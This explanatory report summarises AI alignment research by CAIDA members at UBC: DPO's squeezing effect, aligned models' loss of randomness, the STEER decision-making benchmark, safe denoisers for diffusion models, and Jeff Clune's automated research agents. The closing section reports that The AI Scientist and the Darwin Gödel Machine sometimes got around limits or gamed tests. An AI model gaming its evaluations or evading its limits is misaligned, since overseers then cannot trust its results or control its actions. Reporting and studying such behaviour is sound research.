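Several CAIDA members study how to train and test AI models so that the models behave better, though no member lists alignment as an interest on the centre's roster. They do this research in their own laboratories.

### Why preference tuning can backfire

Preference tuning is a stage of training in which a language model learns to favour the answers people like. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same question and mark the better one in each pair. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), then raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. But several research teams had noticed that after enough DPO, a model becomes less likely to give the preferred answer as well as the rejected one.

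*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) offers an explanation of how large language models learn during finetuning. Yi Ren was a doctoral student at UBC, supervised by Danica Sutherland, a CAIDA member in computer science. They gave a talk on the paper at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

They asked how training a model on one example changes its answers to other questions. For a small training step of size η, they showed that

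change in log-probabilities ≈ −η × A × K × G.

G is the gap between the model's current prediction and the answer in the training example, and it sets the direction and strength of the update. K measures how similarly the model treats the two questions, and therefore how much the update for one affects the other. A depends only on the model's current probabilities and accounts for the requirement that they add up to one.

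For example, when a program that recognises handwritten digits is trained on a picture of a 4, it also becomes slightly more likely to mistake a 9 for a 4, because the two look alike. A language model's answer is a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), so Ren and Sutherland applied the formula token by token.

DPO pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down, and the downward push causes the trouble. Suppose a model gives four possible answers probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and training pushes down the last. The model works with raw scores called logits. It turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. One step of size 1 on the logits has this effect:

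| Answer | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | +0.60 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.07 |
| D (rejected) | 0.05 | −0.95 | 0.01 |

The logits of A, B and C all rise, but A's rises the most, so B and C lose probability. D's probability falls by less than 0.04 while A's rises by almost 0.11, so most of A's gain comes from B and C.

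Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is most harmful when the rejected answer was already unlikely. If the step had pushed down B instead, the probabilities would have become about 0.80, 0.09, 0.08 and 0.04, and most of A's gain would have come from B. Unlikely answers are common in DPO because developers often use pairs written by people or by another model. The preferred answer may also be unlikely, and squeezing can then outweigh the upward push on it.

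To test the theory, they trained six small language models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from each of two public datasets. They then tracked what happened to different kinds of answer to 500 of the questions, including rephrased answers, answers to other questions and jumbled words.

Before DPO, developers usually train a model on good answers alone. During this stage, the models became steadily more likely to answer one question with the answer to another question from the training data. Ren and Sutherland think this may explain some hallucinations, in which a model confidently states something false.

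During direct preference optimization (DPO), every kind of answer the researchers tracked became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they examined the token with the highest probability at each point in the preferred answer. The average log-probability of these top choices rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. By comparison, the earlier training stage had raised the log-probability of the preferred answers from −130 to −90. The top choices do not necessarily make a good answer, and this may be why some models repeat the same phrases after DPO.

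Their remedy sounds like a mistake: they trained the model on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones before starting DPO. The rejected answers were then no longer so unlikely when DPO pushed them down. ChatGPT and Claude compared the resulting model's answers with those of a model trained in the usual way, and chose the new model's answers this often:

| Passes of DPO | ChatGPT as judge | Claude as judge |
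|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The new model was slightly worse before DPO and better afterwards. But the size of the improvement depends heavily on the judge, and both judges were language models. The evidence that squeezing happens is stronger than the evidence that this remedy works.

Squeezing matters for safety because the preferred answer is sometimes a refusal to help with something dangerous. If training makes such refusals less likely, the model may help with dangerous requests more often.

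Other researchers have built on the work. In 2026, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* traced squeezing to the directions in which the training error curves most sharply. A change to the training method that adds little computation and affects only the model's last layer made DPO work better on three models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applied the three-factor formula to models that refuse harmless requests.

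*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren's 2025 doctoral thesis at UBC, extends the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that also makes bad answers less likely. Two more CAIDA members, Xiaoxiao Li and Christos Thrampoulidis, worked on that part. Five other members, including Jeff Clune, sat on Ren's thesis committees. The members clearly work together, but the 2024 paper acknowledges support from the federal chairs programme and two computing networks and does not mention CAIDA.

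### What aligned models lose

Tuning can also make a model too predictable. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared a base model, which had only learned to predict text, with four "aligned" versions of it. These were trained to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, which does not guarantee that a model is safe. Peter West is a CAIDA member whom UBC hired through AIM-SI, and Christopher Potts is at Stanford. West became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair in October 2026, according to UBC's *Dr. Peter West named Canada CIFAR AI Chair* (2026).

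The base model was Meta's Llama 3.1, in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. West and Potts asked each version for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers. The base model's choices were fairly evenly spread. The aligned versions favoured 7, as people commonly do, and Meta's own aligned version chose it most of the time. When asked for ten numbers at once, the aligned versions most often gave ten different ones, which a truly random process would do only about once in 650 attempts.

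They also had the models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that knew how likely they were to make each move. Only an unpredictable player can win as often as it loses against such an opponent. In every hundred rounds, the larger base model lost 15 more than it won, while its aligned versions lost 21 to 50 more than they won. In a hide-and-seek game, the same base model escaped 76% of the time and the aligned versions 31% to 53%. A perfectly random player would escape about 86% of the time.

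In the last test, people compared short poems on four everyday subjects. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four subjects but never the most pleasant, and people's overall preferences matched pleasantness more closely than originality. This test is weaker evidence than the games because it used only four subjects, with five poems per model on each.

The squeezing effect may be part of the explanation, though West and Potts did not test for it. The version trained only on good answers, without any DPO, usually lost the least. But it still became more predictable than the base model, so squeezing cannot explain everything.

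The loss of unpredictability may not always be bad. A model that needs a random number can run a program to get one. Unpredictability is more useful to an agent that bargains on someone's behalf, but West and Potts point out that such competitive settings can also involve deception. Being worse at these games might therefore make a model safer. West and Potts do not recommend releasing untested base models to the public.

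### Testing models as decision-makers

CAIDA's founders wanted AI systems that could help people make decisions, and language models now make some decisions themselves. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to test whether these models decide well. Leyton-Brown wrote the paper with two of his graduate students, Narun Raman and Taylor Lundy, and researchers in Israel and at Stanford.

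They divided economic rationality into 64 skills, from arithmetic to designing auctions. One is ignoring sunk costs, which means abandoning a project that is no longer worth finishing, however much it has already cost. Another is choosing the best response to an opponent's known move. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to write 24,500 multiple-choice questions for 49 of the skills from hand-made templates. Two people checked a tenth of the questions and found 98.5% of those valid.

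The questions are graded by difficulty and cover subjects such as finance and medicine, so a user can test the skills that matter for a particular job. The team also mapped which skills depend on simpler ones. A model that can solve a complicated game but not its individual steps may fail when the game is worded differently.

GPT-4 Turbo scored highest of the 14 models, with 63.6% of answers correct. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 61.7% and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 got 41.7%. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters could not reliably beat random guessing. GPT-4 Turbo did well on the easiest questions, but on those from grade 9 upwards it did about as well as guessing. It did worse than guessing at choosing a best response. Its accuracy on questions about maximising expected value also varied between subjects, and was lowest when the choice was between medical treatments.

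Asking the models to explain their reasoning helped, sometimes by a lot. On a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is a perfect score, GPT-4 Turbo rose from 8% to 51% on one test of consistent attitudes to risk.

Some of STEER's "right" answers are debatable. Suppose someone can choose between $50 for certain and a 60% chance of $100. The gamble is worth $60 on average, so it is the right answer by STEER's standard, but a sensible person who needs the money might take the $50. Raman and colleagues say they chose this standard as a convenient reference point, not because it is right for everyone. They had no human scores for comparison.

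The 2024 scores are a poor guide to today's agents, because much stronger models have appeared since and would probably answer many of the questions that GPT-4 Turbo got wrong. *STEER-ME* (2025), a successor from Leyton-Brown's group, tests microeconomic reasoning. The idea of testing a skill across subjects, along with the simpler skills it depends on, will probably stay useful longer than the scores. Even a perfect score would fall well short of the provable safety that CAIDA once called for in autonomous systems.

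### Keeping image and text generators away from harmful content

Mi Jung Park, a CAIDA member in computer science, has federal funding specifically for AI safety. In June 2025, Park's project was one of the first ten in a new safety programme at CIFAR, and the only one from UBC. Each project received $100,000 for a year and could support up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). The programme is the independent research arm of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal body, and CIFAR says it covers the short-term and long-term risks of the most advanced AI. UBC's Data Science Institute provided matching funds for a postdoctoral researcher.

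Park's project is about diffusion models, which generate a picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. These models can produce sexual or otherwise harmful images and reproduce private information from their training data. Retraining a large model to prevent this is expensive, so Park's group instead changes how a trained model generates its output.

At each step, a diffusion model predicts the clean picture behind the noise. This prediction is an average over all the pictures that could be there, some safe and some unsafe. The group's "safe denoiser" removes the unsafe part:

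safe prediction = ordinary prediction + β × (ordinary prediction − unsafe prediction).

If u is the chance that the picture behind the noise is unsafe, then β is u / (1 − u). For example, if u is 10% and a pixel's brightness averages 10 in the safe pictures and 20 in the unsafe ones, the ordinary prediction is 11. β is one ninth, so the correction is one ninth of 11 − 20, or −1, which lowers the prediction to 10, the safe average. When u is small, β is close to zero and the picture hardly changes.

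In theory, this generates exactly what a model trained only on safe pictures would have generated. But *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) explains that calculating β exactly would mean going through almost all the training data at every step. The group has to approximate β, so the theoretical guarantee does not fully hold. The method also requires examples of what the model should avoid, and it may not catch kinds of harm missing from those examples.

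According to Park, the group published the project's original method at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and presented a broader version as a talk at ICLR 2026. Brooks (2026), in *Privacy by Design*, says the grant funded Mingyu Kim, the postdoctoral researcher who led this work. The group then turned to models that generate text by diffusion, for which existing safety methods had proved inadequate. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) adapts the method to text, and *The Tokens Strike Back* followed in October 2026. Most leading language models instead write one token at a time, so they would need a different technique.

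### Jeff Clune and automated AI research

Jeff Clune, a UBC computer scientist and CAIDA member with a federal research chair, has warned about extreme risks from AI while building systems that do AI research by themselves. He co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024) with first author Yoshua Bengio and 23 others. The paper warned that people could permanently lose control of autonomous AI systems, and called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

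In the same year, Clune helped develop The AI Scientist with the Japanese company Sakana AI and others. The system generates an idea in machine learning, writes the code, runs the experiments and drafts a paper. In 2025 Clune's group and Sakana AI followed it with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a programming agent that rewrites its own code. It keeps an archive of earlier versions, modifies them and tests the results. Its score on a set of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%, although its underlying language model did not change.

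Automated research could bring scientific and medical discoveries much sooner, but it could also make AI more powerful before anyone knows how to control it. Both projects showed small warning signs, as the systems sometimes got around limits or gamed a test instead of doing what the researchers wanted.

Clune and the other developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine addressed such concerns by running the agent in an isolated environment under human supervision and recording its changes. They also argued in their paper that self-improvement could make AI safer if researchers made safety one of the goals. The precautions were sensible for an experiment of this size, but other people can use the published method without them. Making safety a goal would also require a safety test that the system could not game.
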